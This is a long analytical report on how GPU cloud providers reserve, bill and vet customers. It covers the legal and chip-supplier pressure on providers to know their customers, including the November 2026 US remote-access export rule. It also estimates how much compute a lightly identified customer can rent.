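AWS confirms the reservation immediately. It bills the account between 5 minutes and 12 hours after the purchase, according to its *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*. If it can't process the payment within 12 hours, or at least 5 minutes before the block starts, it releases the machines. A customer therefore can't run up a large unpaid bill on a block the way it could with on-demand machines.

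AWS doesn't count machines in a Capacity Block against the on-demand limits, which are zero for GPUs on a new account. But AWS has a separate quota for Capacity Blocks, so a new customer probably can't reserve 512 GPUs on the first day, even with enough money.

Classmethod, a Japanese company that supports AWS customers, quotes AWS's definition of this quota in Classmethod's *キャパシティブロック予約を利用して P5 系 インスタンスを起動する際に、考慮する制限値を教えてください* (2024). AWS counts the vCPUs in all the blocks that are active at the same time in a region. It applies one limit to the account and another to the customer's whole organisation. Ten eight-H100 machines need a quota of 1,920 vCPUs, and a full block needs:

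64 × 192 = 12,288 vCPUs

A new AWS account's default quota for Capacity Blocks is most likely zero. AWS Fundamentals, a third-party source, lists a default of zero for all ten machine types it covers, from A100 machines to the newest UltraServers, and says customers can request more. AWS's own *Amazon EC2 endpoints and quotas* doesn't settle this, because it has no entry for Capacity Blocks and refers readers to another guide for limits on machine types.

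There are two reasons to trust the third-party list. Its on-demand and spot defaults match those AWS publishes. Jamison, writing on AWS's website for startups, also treats Capacity Blocks as having separate quota codes from on-demand and spot machines, but doesn't give their default values.

If the default is zero, a new customer has to request an increase before reserving any GPUs. AWS might send a large request to a human reviewer, who could ask who the customer is and what the machines are for. In that case, a customer can reserve the maximum of 512 GPUs in one block only after approval, so the figure is a poor guide to what a new account can do.

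AWS restricts this product even though customers pay for it in advance, probably because prepayment doesn't eliminate card fraud and because a customer who mistakenly reserves 64 machines instead of 6 can't cancel. AWS may also want to stop one buyer from taking all the machines in a region, although it could do this by raising the price.

### Reservations at Azure and Google Cloud

An Azure capacity reservation doesn't help a customer whose GPU quota is zero, because Microsoft requires the same quota to reserve machines as to run them. Azure must also have enough machines free. It doesn't partially fill reservations, so a customer who asks for ten machines when Azure has nine gets none.

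Google Cloud also counts reserved GPUs against quota, so a new customer at any of the three hyperscalers probably needs approval before making a reservation. AWS, however, decides on quota for Capacity Blocks separately from on-demand quota. It could refuse a customer on-demand GPUs because of a short payment history and still approve a prepaid block, since the history matters less once the customer has paid. It is unknown whether AWS's reviewers reason this way.

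### What a long contract involves

Large customers of the hyperscalers usually negotiate their terms. An enterprise agreement sets prices and conditions for a whole organisation, often in return for a minimum spend over one or more years. The contract names a legal entity, and someone with authority to bind that entity signs it. The provider normally sends invoices instead of charging a card, so it has good reason to check the company's finances first. The hyperscalers reveal little about how they do this, but Google publishes its conditions for monthly invoicing, which are a fairly light test.

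A large customer also gets an account manager, who can help it obtain scarce chips. When AWS launched its B300 machines, it offered them in Oregon through Capacity Blocks and Savings Plans. It told customers who wanted an on-demand reservation to contact their account manager, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available* (2025). A Savings Plan gives customers a lower price if they commit to spending a set amount per hour for one or three years, but it doesn't reserve any machines. A newcomer without an account manager therefore had to buy a Capacity Block to be sure of getting a B300 machine. AWS has since added B300 blocks in five more locations.

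An Enterprise Agreement with Azure raises the default quota to 350 vCPUs, both for the region and for each machine family. But Microsoft's examples are general-purpose families, so an enterprise customer may still start with no GPU quota. Priority over other customers when machines are short probably matters more than the higher default.

Even a well-known company with a contract may have to wait. On a podcast released on 23 October 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that AWS had already sold most of its large capacity allocations for 2027 and a good part of those for 2028. EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Large AWS Capacity Blocks Are Sold Out for 2026* (2026) reported that Amazon expected to leave some demand unmet despite planning to invest about $220 billion in 2026. The headline is misleading, because Jassy seems to have meant large commitments in general, not the AWS product called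 Capacity Blocks.

Jassy has an interest in describing demand as strong, and The Information reported an excess of GPU servers a month after his remarks. But according to InfoQ, engineers discussing the remarks said they had trouble getting even ordinary AWS machines on demand, and reported similar shortages at other providers.

Long commitments are risky for customers too. Aran Khanna, whose company Archera insures these commitments, told SiliconANGLE that customers must commit to a dollar amount for up to three years even though new chips come out every year. Archera keeps part of the customer's discount as a premium and pays for any commitment the customer doesn't use. It is now extending this cover to neocloud contracts. The insurance could encourage smaller companies to sign contracts they would otherwise avoid, but it wouldn't reduce the provider's need to know who is signing.

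### Neoclouds that sell by contract

Some neoclouds are less open to newcomers than AWS. Crusoe, for example, rents out its H100s and newer chips only by contract. Desai says the contract reserves particular hardware for a fixed term and records the price. The reservation and price must both be in place before the customer can start a machine. Crusoe's support staff pass requests for these GPUs to Sales. At AWS, a customer who has the quota can reserve an H100, B200 or B300 machine for a day without negotiating.

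CoreWeave sells on a much larger scale. It had a backlog of about $132.5 billion, meaning work that customers have signed for and CoreWeave has yet to deliver, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion. At that pace, it would take about nine years to deliver everything it has sold:

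$132.5 billion ÷ $3.66 billion ≈ 36 quarters

CoreWeave's backlog is about ten times the roughly $13 billion of revenue it expects for 2026. The company is growing quickly, so it will presumably need less than ten years to work through the backlog, but it must serve these customers before it can offer much to anyone else. A few of them are very large. OpenAI's contracts total more than $22 billion, about a sixth of the backlog, although CoreWeave has probably delivered some of that work already.

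A company with such a backlog has little interest in a newcomer who wants a few GPUs this week. So the neoclouds with the biggest contracts are not a fast, open alternative to the hyperscalers, though Runpod and part of Nebius's business are.

### What prepayment replaces

In large deals, prepayment also helps the provider pay for its data centres. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reported that customers paid CoreWeave $2.1 billion in advance in the third quarter, more than its operating cash flow. CoreWeave expects $9 billion in prepayments, almost a quarter of the $37 billion to $39 billion it plans to invest in 2026, although the prepayments may arrive over a longer period.

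CoreWeave has reason to want this money. It paid $846 million in net interest in the quarter and lost $709 million overall. It has also ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026). Global Data Center Hub says customers have become CoreWeave's key lender.

Paying CoreWeave in advance shifts credit risk from the provider to the customer, who could lose some of the money if the company fails. A sensible customer will therefore examine CoreWeave's finances as carefully as CoreWeave examines theirs.

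How much the provider needs to know about the buyer depends on how much of the price is still owed. For the two-year B300 commitment that Khanna described, AWS's Capacity Block rate of $112.32 an hour for an eight-B300 machine gives a rough idea of the sums, though a two-year contract would probably be cheaper:

$112.32 × 17,520 hours ≈ $1.97 million

With 25 to 30% due upfront, the customer would pay about $490,000 to $590,000 at signing and still owe about $1.4 million to $1.5 million, so the provider needs to know whom it can sue for the rest. When a customer pays for a Capacity Block in full, AWS has nothing left to collect, so it doesn't have that reason to check who the customer is.

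AWS can still learn something about a customer from the size of the payment. An ordinary card with a $5,000 limit would cover five eight-H100 machines (40 GPUs) for a day, but very few cards would cover the $893,018 price of a full block for two weeks. A customer spending that much is probably a business paying from a company bank account, which gives AWS a name that a bank has checked. This is a side effect of the price, not a rule, and it doesn't help AWS identify customers who buy the cheapest reservations.

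A provider may know who paid for the machines without knowing who is using them. A customer can share a Capacity Block with other accounts in its AWS organisation, which might belong to another team or a subsidiary, and AWS charges the reservation to the account that bought it. Because AWS allows sharing only within one organisation, it at least knows which customer is responsible.

Even after negotiating a contract, a provider may not know who controls the buyer. A credit assessment measures whether a company can pay, and a company with rich backers can pass it without the provider learning who they are. Unless a law or a chip supplier requires it to find out, a provider that has been paid has little commercial reason to do so.

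## What must providers check by law, and what do chip suppliers demand?

No US law in force in December 2026 appears to require a cloud provider to check an identity document before renting out a GPU. Sanctions law bars providers from serving certain people and companies. Since 19 November 2026, export rules have required operators of data centres outside the United States to find out where their largest customers, and those customers' parent companies, are headquartered. India and China require providers to identify ordinary customers too. Chip suppliers have begun to ask who rents their products, sometimes going beyond what the law requires.

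### The 2024 proposal to verify foreign customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. The proposal carried out an executive order President Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers for attacks.

Each provider would have needed a written "customer identification program" to collect the customer's name, postal and email addresses, phone number, payment details and IP addresses, and to verify the customer's identity using documents or other evidence suited to the risk. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, including anyone holding at least 25%. Foreign companies reselling American cloud services would have had to run similar programs.

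The proposal applied to customers of any size. The 2021 order covers free trials, so a student in Brazil using $300 of trial credit would have gone through the same programme as a large company. Americans would probably have had to answer questions too, because providers need some evidence to tell who is foreign. Commerce offered to exempt providers with adequate anti-abuse programmes, which fits the original concern about hacking.

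The proposal would also have made providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. President Biden had called for this in his October 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The 2021 order stayed in place, so Commerce could still have gone ahead with the identity checks.

Commerce doesn't appear to have done so. AWS, Microsoft and Google describe no general identity check on foreign customers, which the 2024 proposal would require if it were in force. The November 2026 rule doesn't put the proposal into force either, because it amends the export regulations, and the proposal belonged to a separate set of rules. The proposal doesn't seem to bind any provider, though it is unclear whether Commerce formally withdrew it or left it pending.

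### Sanctions apply to the smallest customer

American companies may not do business with people and companies on the Treasury's sanctions lists, or with companies at least half owned by listed parties. They also need permission for most business with places under a broad embargo, such as Iran and North Korea. These rules have no exemption for small sales, so they apply even to a $10 GPU rental.

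The Treasury can fine a company for serving a customer under sanctions even if the company didn't know. It doesn't prescribe a particular identity check, but the risk of a fine gives providers a reason to compare customers' names and locations with sanctions lists. This screening relies on the details the provider holds, so it can miss a customer who gives a false name or a company whose name doesn't reveal who owns it.

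In 2023 Microsoft, which has a large compliance staff, agreed to pay the Treasury about $3 million over sales of software and related services to customers in places including Crimea, Iran and Cuba. It had sold many of the products through resellers and often lacked full information about the final customer. Its screening also missed some listed parties whose names were in Cyrillic or Chinese script. Most of these sales were not cloud rentals, but a GPU cloud that sells through resellers has the same difficulty identifying its final customers.

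Sanctions law therefore encourages providers to learn more about customers, but a thinly identified customer can pass the screening without proving anything.

### Europe and Asia

The EU and the UK have their own sanctions lists, with similar effects. Neither appears to require cloud providers in general to verify customers. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents. Its AI Act puts duties on those who develop and use AI systems. Developers must notify the European Commission if training a model took more than a set amount of computation, but the cloud provider that rented out the GPUs has no similar duty to report the developer.

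India has the clearest legal duty to identify customers. Directions issued in 2022 by CERT-In, its national cybersecurity agency, require data centres and cloud providers to record customers' validated names, addresses and contact numbers, their purpose in hiring the service, and their "ownership pattern". Providers must keep these records for at least five years after a customer leaves. This is why AWS asks Indian customers for documents and a purpose at signup. The directions seem to require more than AWS's published steps, which include no check on who owns a company. AWS may collect that information another way, or the customer's own statement may be enough to comply.

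Chinese cloud companies require real-name registration under the country's Cybersecurity Law. Since 2025, Malaysia, where foreign companies have built many data centres, has required a permit to send advanced American AI chips out of the country. The permit rule doesn't cover customers who rent chips that stay in Malaysia.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced American chip could often rent one abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through a cloud was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls therefore didn't stop data centres from serving customers in countries where shipping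 the same chips would have required a licence.

The controls on physical sales were already stricter. In May, the bureau issued guidance explaining that selling chips to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent has required a licence anywhere outside the United States since 2023 (Tolomia, 2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could therefore rent H100s from a local data centre, but if it wanted to buy them, the seller needed a licence.

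The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule on rented computing power, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, and China is by far the most important for this purpose. The bureau decides applications case by case.

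The rule text covers data centres "wherever located", although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as restricting shipments to data centres in the embargoed countries. A Finnish data centre can fall under the rule if it rents to the German subsidiary of a Chinese company, but probably not if it rents to a Chinese student, because the test concerns companies and large amounts of computing power.

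The licence must be obtained by whoever exports the chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within one, rather than by the customer. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies after the chips arrive, its owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, needs the licence, because US export law counts a change in how an item is used as a "transfer" even if the item doesn't move. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the duty applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale, and that the rule still covers chips built into a foreign-made server.

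The duty depends on "knowledge", which US export law defines broadly to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. The authorities can infer that awareness if a company ignored facts it knew or deliberately avoided learning more. A provider that rents 1,000 GPUs to a shell company with a Shenzhen phone number can't protect itself by not asking who the parent is. But a provider that made reasonable enquiries and received convincing false answers has a much better defence than it would under sanctions law, where the Treasury can fine a company without proving knowledge.

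The new licence requirement does not seem to cover data centres in the United States, because a sale between American companies for domestic use is neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country. If so, a large rental by a Chinese company could require a licence in Finland but not in Ohio, where the American government has far more power to inspect the data centre. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Congress may change this. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, and *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) expected it or a similar bill to advance.

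### How many GPUs are 12 million TPP?

Morrison Foerster and Wiley Rein both give the threshold for significant computing power as 12,000,000 "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

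12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion:

4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

The table uses the same method for the GPUs that clouds most often rent out for large AI jobs.

| GPU | TPP per GPU | GPUs at the threshold | Eight-GPU machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | about 2,400 | about 300 |
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 | 95 |
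| B200 | 36,000 | about 333 | 42 |

This is a large rental for a startup but a modest one for a company that trains leading models. At the AWS reservation price of August 2026, 95 machines with eight H100s each would cost about $3,900 an hour. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips and about the same TPP. That cluster had 2,048 × 15,800 ≈ 32.4 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold.

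TPP measures the chips' processing speed rather than the total computation they perform, so a customer with 400 H100s for a year stays below the threshold despite doing far more computation than one with 800 for a week. Using speed makes the rule easier to apply at the start of a rental, when a provider knows how many chips it is supplying but not how long the customer will keep them.

Providers must add up the computing power in "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities whose operators connect them to share resources, balance work and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, an operator might provide Chinese companies with 400 H100s in Finland and 400 in France. Neither site reaches the threshold of 760, but if the two are linked, their total of 800 exceeds it. Under this description, two sites shouldn't count as one just because they have the same owner,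 but most clouds connect their sites to some extent, and it is unclear how close the connection must be.

It is also unclear whether the provider must add up computing power across all the customers in question or separately for each one. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power provided to "companies", which suggests a single total, while Wiley Rein refers to "an entity", which suggests separate totals. The rule's own summary uses both forms. Under a single total, a data centre could need a licence because it has many small Chinese customers, even if none of them rents more than a few machines. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of calculating the total as key subjects for industry comments, which the bureau will accept until 19 January 2027.

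### Existing services and exemptions

A data centre that was already providing this much computing power to such companies before the rule came out has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect on 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", which could stop them from buying more American chips. For a growing neocloud, this may be a more serious threat than a fine.

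Morrison Foerster says the bureau also makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier services of this kind were legal. Operators that relied on the position the bureau took in 2009 and 2014 may have to defend the legality of their past services as well as apply for permission to continue.

The licence requirement doesn't cover commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that an online shop or social network shows each user. The bureau considers them a lesser threat to national security. The same type of GPU can train a recommender one week and a language model the next, so a provider using this exemption needs to know what the customer is doing with the GPUs. That is harder to establish than where the customer has its headquarters. A provider usually can't inspect a customer's code, so it would probably have to rely on a contract, the customer's explanation and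 whatever patterns of use it can see from outside.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller files certain reports. AWS, Microsoft and Google can therefore keep expanding in Singapore without this licence, while a Singaporean neocloud needs one for every new shipment. If local providers grow more slowly as a result, more new customers in the region will have to use the hyperscalers' quota process.

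### What smaller rentals need

The bureau expects data centres to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the embargoed countries. Ordinary signup details can't meet that standard, because a card and a billing address in Singapore could belong to a local startup or to a subsidiary of a company in Beijing.

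Most self-service rentals are far too small to pass the threshold by themselves:

- The 18 H100s that Runpod's default spending cap allows come to about 2% of it.
- The 32 H100s and 32 H200s that Nebius allowed new customers in Finland in May come to about 8%.
- A full AWS Capacity Block of 512 H100s comes to about 67%, while 512 B200s would exceed it by more than half.

If the threshold applies to each customer separately, a provider outside the United States can reasonably run only light checks on the first two kinds of customer. It would need to look into ownership only when a customer approached several hundred GPUs, and by then the two would usually be negotiating a contract anyway. It would still have to notice when several accounts belong to one company.

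If the threshold covers all such customers together, compliance is harder because the provider needs at least a rough idea of where every business customer has its headquarters. Twelve Chinese companies that each used the whole Nebius allowance in Finland would have 768 GPUs in total, just over the limit for H100s. The provider could ask each customer to name its ultimate parent and confirm the answer only for larger accounts. Or it could cap the total number of GPUs that unverified customers can rent at a site, so that they couldn't exceed the threshold even if all of them were Chinese companies.

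None of this amounts to an identity check on every customer. A provider can establish that a company's parent is in Stockholm without seeing anyone's passport, and an individual renting one GPU has no headquarters to check. The official aim is also narrower, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as closing a way around the controls on shipping chips. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.

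The rule may still change signup in practice, because a compliance department that has to defend its decisions to the US government may find it simpler to ask every business customer about ownership than to work out whose ownership matters. At the start of December the rule had been in force for barely two weeks, so any such change has had little time to show.

### Conditions that come with the chips

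Providers can also take on identity checks as a condition of getting hardware. In January 2026 the US government relaxed its policy on selling some AI chips to China, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security limited the change to chips below 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP) and under a memory bandwidth limit. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the B200, at 36,000 TPP, doesn't. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters must certify, among other things, that safeguards are in place for know-your-customer checks and remote access. This makes checks on cloud customers legally binding, but only through the licence for a particular sale.

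Nvidia has reportedly gone further and demanded that neoclouds hand over their customer lists. The claim comes from The Information, and the other outlets that repeat it don't independently confirm it. Nvidia has a legal reason to ask, because under the November rule it needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide enough computing power to Chinese companies. A seller that avoids finding out may count as knowing.

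The request is uncomfortable for a neocloud because its customer list is among its most valuable secrets and Nvidia also supplies its competitors. But refusing is difficult, because most neoclouds depend on Nvidia for nearly everything they rent out. AWS and Google have more bargaining power because they design their own AI chips and buy Nvidia's in enormous quantities. Neoclouds may therefore face more outside pressure than hyperscalers to know their customers, even though some neoclouds ask for less at signup.

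A neocloud can list only what it knows about its customers. For a new customer paying by card, that may be little more than an email address. Nvidia would learn a good deal about large tenants from the list it demands, but it still couldn't identify a customer like this unless the neocloud started collecting more information.

Nvidia also reportedly requires neoclouds outside the United States to run a monitoring tool. Such monitoring could help detect smuggling by showing whether chips are still where the buyer said they would be. It is much weaker evidence about remote customers, because a GPU in a Malaysian data centre has the same location whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai.

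Some server sellers have reportedly refused to supply clouds that serve Chinese companies. The pressure has been strongest in South-East Asia. Nanos, Patel and Sherman cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries there. They add that Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers in the region that they can't deliver servers already on order. They also cite reports that operators who rented space to Chinese companies now want to offload their Nvidia hardware, and that lenders have frozen financing for such projects.

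These are second-hand accounts of a market two weeks after a major rule change, and some of the orders may resume once sellers obtain licences. If the accounts are right, suppliers and lenders are being stricter than the rule requires, since it allows licensed sales and doesn't restrict rentals below the threshold. A neocloud that could lose its chip supply because of one tenant has a stronger reason to investigate new customers than one facing only a small chance of a fine.

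### Identity checks above a compute threshold

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a more selective system in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The US government would require cloud providers to verify only customers who rent enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI models. Providers would keep records on these customers and report high-risk ones to the government.

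Egan and Heim argued that controlling access to a cloud is more precise than controlling chip sales. An exporter can't easily take back a chip it has shipped, and the buyer can use it for anything. A cloud provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut off access at any time. The scheme would also let the government see who was building very large models, and close the gap in export controls that the November rule later addressed.

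Egan and Heim wanted the government to work out the threshold with industry and revise it over time. A fixed threshold would soon cover too many customers as chips got faster and ordinary companies rented more of them. It could also cover too few, because better training methods let developers achieve the same results with less computation.

Cost is the easiest objection to answer, provided that the threshold is high. Biden's 2023 order on AI used 10²⁶ operations of total training computation as its reporting threshold. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion sixteen-bit operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that:

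10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 989 trillion × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 70 million GPU-hours

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $480 million at AWS's on-demand price of $6.88 per GPU-hour. Even a $50,000 identity check would be trivial by comparison, and the provider would already know who its customer was. The same run would take more than ten years on 760 H100s, so the November rule applies to far smaller customers than a scheme based on 10²⁶ would. The objection is stronger at lower thresholds, because if providers had to investigate every customer's owners, as the 2024 proposal would have required for foreign companies, the check could cost more than a small rental brings in.

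Privacy is a harder problem. Verification creates files of identity documents that thieves can steal, and reports to the government could reveal a company's unannounced projects. A high threshold exempts nearly all customers, and providers can measure usage from their own billing records without reading anyone's code or data. But this protection depends on the threshold staying high. Once providers have built systems for checking large customers, a later government could extend the checks to small customers at little extra expense, and no technical safeguard would prevent it.

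Customers might also move to providers abroad. Egan and Heim proposed that the United States persuade other countries to adopt matching rules. The November rule shows that the American government can also attach conditions to the chips themselves, which lets it reach data centres in countries without such a law. This works as long as foreign clouds need American chips. It does little about clouds that run on Chinese chips, and strict conditions give customers more reason to use those clouds, even if the chips are slower and in short supply.

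The US government has also considered thresholds for buying chips. Fudan University says that Bloomberg and other outlets reported in March on a plan to sort export licences into tiers by how much computing power a company wanted to buy. Purchases of fewer than 1,000 GB300s, one of Nvidia's newest chips, would have fallen into the lowest tier and received lighter treatment. The bureau withdrew the plan before formally issuing it. Even if each GB300 counted for no more than a B200, 1,000 of them would total 36 million TPP, three times the threshold that the November rule now sets for rentals by Chinese companies.

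A threshold suited to training does little to catch small rentals that could still do harm. A model of 70 billion parameters runs on two H100s, and someone could use it for fraud or hacking without coming near any of these limits. The 2024 proposal had no minimum size, so it would have covered that customer if they were foreign. Egan and Heim accepted that their scheme wouldn't address every risk from AI and offered it as an addition to other measures.

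## How much capacity can a thinly identified customer reach?

One honest customer could run about 90 high-end GPUs at once without any provider reviewing the account, if the machines are available and Nebius still gives new accounts the quotas it listed in May 2026. Nebius would supply 72 of them, Runpod 18 and the hyperscalers none. Few individuals could afford this for long, because the 90 GPUs together cost about $439 an hour.

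### Counting the GPUs

The customer is an individual outside India who opens one account each at AWS, Azure, Google Cloud, Runpod and Nebius, gives true details and pays every bill. The count of 90 rests on these assumptions:

- The customer rents ordinary on-demand machines, not preemptible ones or managed services such as Google's Cloud Run.
- Nebius has kept its May quotas.
- Runpod still caps new accounts at $80 an hour.
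- Prices are those of November 2026.
- The machines are free when the customer wants them, which was often untrue in 2026.

| Provider | High-end GPUs without a review | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 0 | – |
| Azure | Probably 0 | – |
| Google Cloud | Probably 0 | – |
| Runpod | 18 H100s | $79 |
| Nebius | 32 H100s and 40 H200s | $360 |
| Total | 90 | $439 |

The figure of 90 GPUs excludes Lambda, Together AI, Vultr, DigitalOcean and Verda because it's unclear how many GPUs they allow a new account. A customer who also signed up with them could probably get more.

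The Nebius figure is the sum of 32 H100s and 32 H200s in Finland and 8 H200s in Paris, which can be added because each region has its own quotas. According to Nebius' *Types of payers*, an individual's account becomes active automatically once the customer has added a card and paid the first $25. Under the terms of its free trial, since suspended, Nebius also charged $25 when a customer switched to paid use, and raised all the account's quotas to their default values. Neither document mentions an identity check.

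Nebius advertises access without approval to "up to 32 NVIDIA GPUs" and specifies H100s and H200s. This could mean 32 of each, as in the May quota list, or 32 altogether, which would reduce the customer's total from 90 to 50. The quota list is more specific, so 72 is the better estimate for Nebius.

Counting preemptible machines would push the number far higher on paper:

4 regions × 128 machines × 8 GPUs = 4,096 GPUs

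Nebius is very unlikely to have that many GPUs idle, and its *AI Cloud pricing* warns that their prices can change as often as every 15 minutes. The estimate excludes these GPUs because outsiders can't tell how many a newcomer could get this way.

### Card or quota: which runs out first?

Nebius listed the H100 at $4.50 an hour and the H200 at $5.40 in November:

(32 × $4.50) + (40 × $5.40) = $360 an hour

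$360 × 720 hours = $259,200 for 30 days

The first payment of $25 would last about four minutes. After that Nebius charges the card each time spending reaches its unpublished billing threshold.

The threshold doesn't limit the number of GPUs as long as the charges succeed. With a threshold of $500, for example, Nebius would charge the card about every 83 minutes, or more than 500 times in 30 days. The customer's bank might well block such frequent charges. The customer can avoid them by paying in advance, and Nebius makes the money available immediately.

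So the quota limits how many GPUs the customer can run at any moment, and the card limits for how long. The 72 GPUs cost an average of $5 an hour each, which gives these rough figures:

| Money available | GPU-hours | Time with all 72 GPUs | GPUs for a full 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 200 | 2.8 hours | 0 |
| $5,000 | 1,000 | 14 hours | 1 |
| $50,000 | 10,000 | 5.8 days | 13 |
| $259,200 | 51,840 | 30 days | 72 |

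A card with a $5,000 limit covers the full quota of GPUs for an afternoon and evening, or one or two GPUs for a month. The quota is the tighter limit only for customers who can spend a quarter of a million dollars a month, and few of them have given their provider only an email address and a card.

A small budget buys more time on preemptible GPUs. At Nebius's lowest listed price of $0.79 an hour, $5,000 buys about 6,300 GPU-hours instead of 1,000. However, the price rises with demand, so a customer who needs the GPUs at busy times will pay more.

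The same 72 GPUs cost 19% more in November than in June. *Nebius GPU rental pricing* (2026), from a price comparison site, listed Nebius's H100 at $3.85 an hour and its H200 at $4.50 in June, or about $303 an hour for all 72.

Customers who sign up on a website also pay more than those who negotiate. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an index of actual neocloud deals was at $2.74 per H100-hour in mid-October, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53. That median was preliminary and came from only 36 listings. Nebius's $4.50 is well above both.

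Buying the hardware would cost far more upfront. In July, Spheron, which rents out GPUs, put the price of one H100 card at $25,000 to $35,000. Even if H200s cost no more, 72 cards without servers would cost between $1.8 million and $2.5 million, or seven to ten months of rent at Nebius.

### What 72 GPUs can compute

An H200 is as fast as an H100 but has more memory. At 40% of peak speed, the 72 GPUs perform this many operations in 30 days:

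72 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 7.4 × 10²²

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 6,800 times as many as the 72 GPUs could perform in a month, so they would need more than 550 years to complete the run. Developers rarely publish these figures, so newer models may have taken more.

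Some leading models take less computation. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and often considerably less. backslashN worries that this weakens proposals to control AI by monitoring large clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers only most of this year's Claude models, so the biggest may have used more. Even 10²⁶ operations would take the 72 GPUs about 111 years.

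The gap is widening. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Extrapolating back at that rate from Grok 4, released in July 2025, puts the frontier at 7 × 10²² operations around the start of 2020. GPT-3, which OpenAI released later that year, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, or four times as many as the 72 GPUs can do in a month.

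With 7.4 × 10²² operations, the customer could train a language model of 7 billion parameters on about 1.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The model would be small by current standards, but modern methods would make it much better than one trained with the same computation in 2020.

Even that total is too high for a single run, because it treats the 72 GPUs as one cluster. The eight in Paris are too far from Finland to be much use in the same run. The H100s and H200s in Finland are probably on separate fast networks, in which case the largest group of one GPU type is 32 and the month's total for a single run falls to about 3.3 × 10²². Nebius's other quotas are less of an obstacle. In May, a new account could create five clusters of linked machines per region and, in Finland, use about 4 terabytes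 of each of four kinds of storage.

Comparing the rental with a frontier training run understates what the customer can do with models that others have already trained. Further training of a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations:

6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹

At the same 40% of peak speed, 32 H100s would finish in just under an hour for about $133. Setting up the software and repeating failed attempts would probably cost more than the run.

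Running a finished model depends mainly on memory. At two H100s or two H200s per copy, the customer could run 36 copies of a 70-billion-parameter model. One machine with eight H200s has about 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, with a little to spare. The H200 quotas in the two regions cover five such machines. Each costs $43.20 an hour, so a customer with $1,000 could run one for about 23 hours.

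The 72 GPUs are also far below the threshold in the new US rule on remote access. At about 15,800 TPP each, they total:

72 × 15,800 ≈ 1.14 million TPP

This is 9.5% of the 12 million threshold at which a data centre serving Chinese companies needs a licence, even if Nebius's sites in Finland and Paris count as linked. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider serving Chinese companies from separate computing capacity.

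### After months of paid bills

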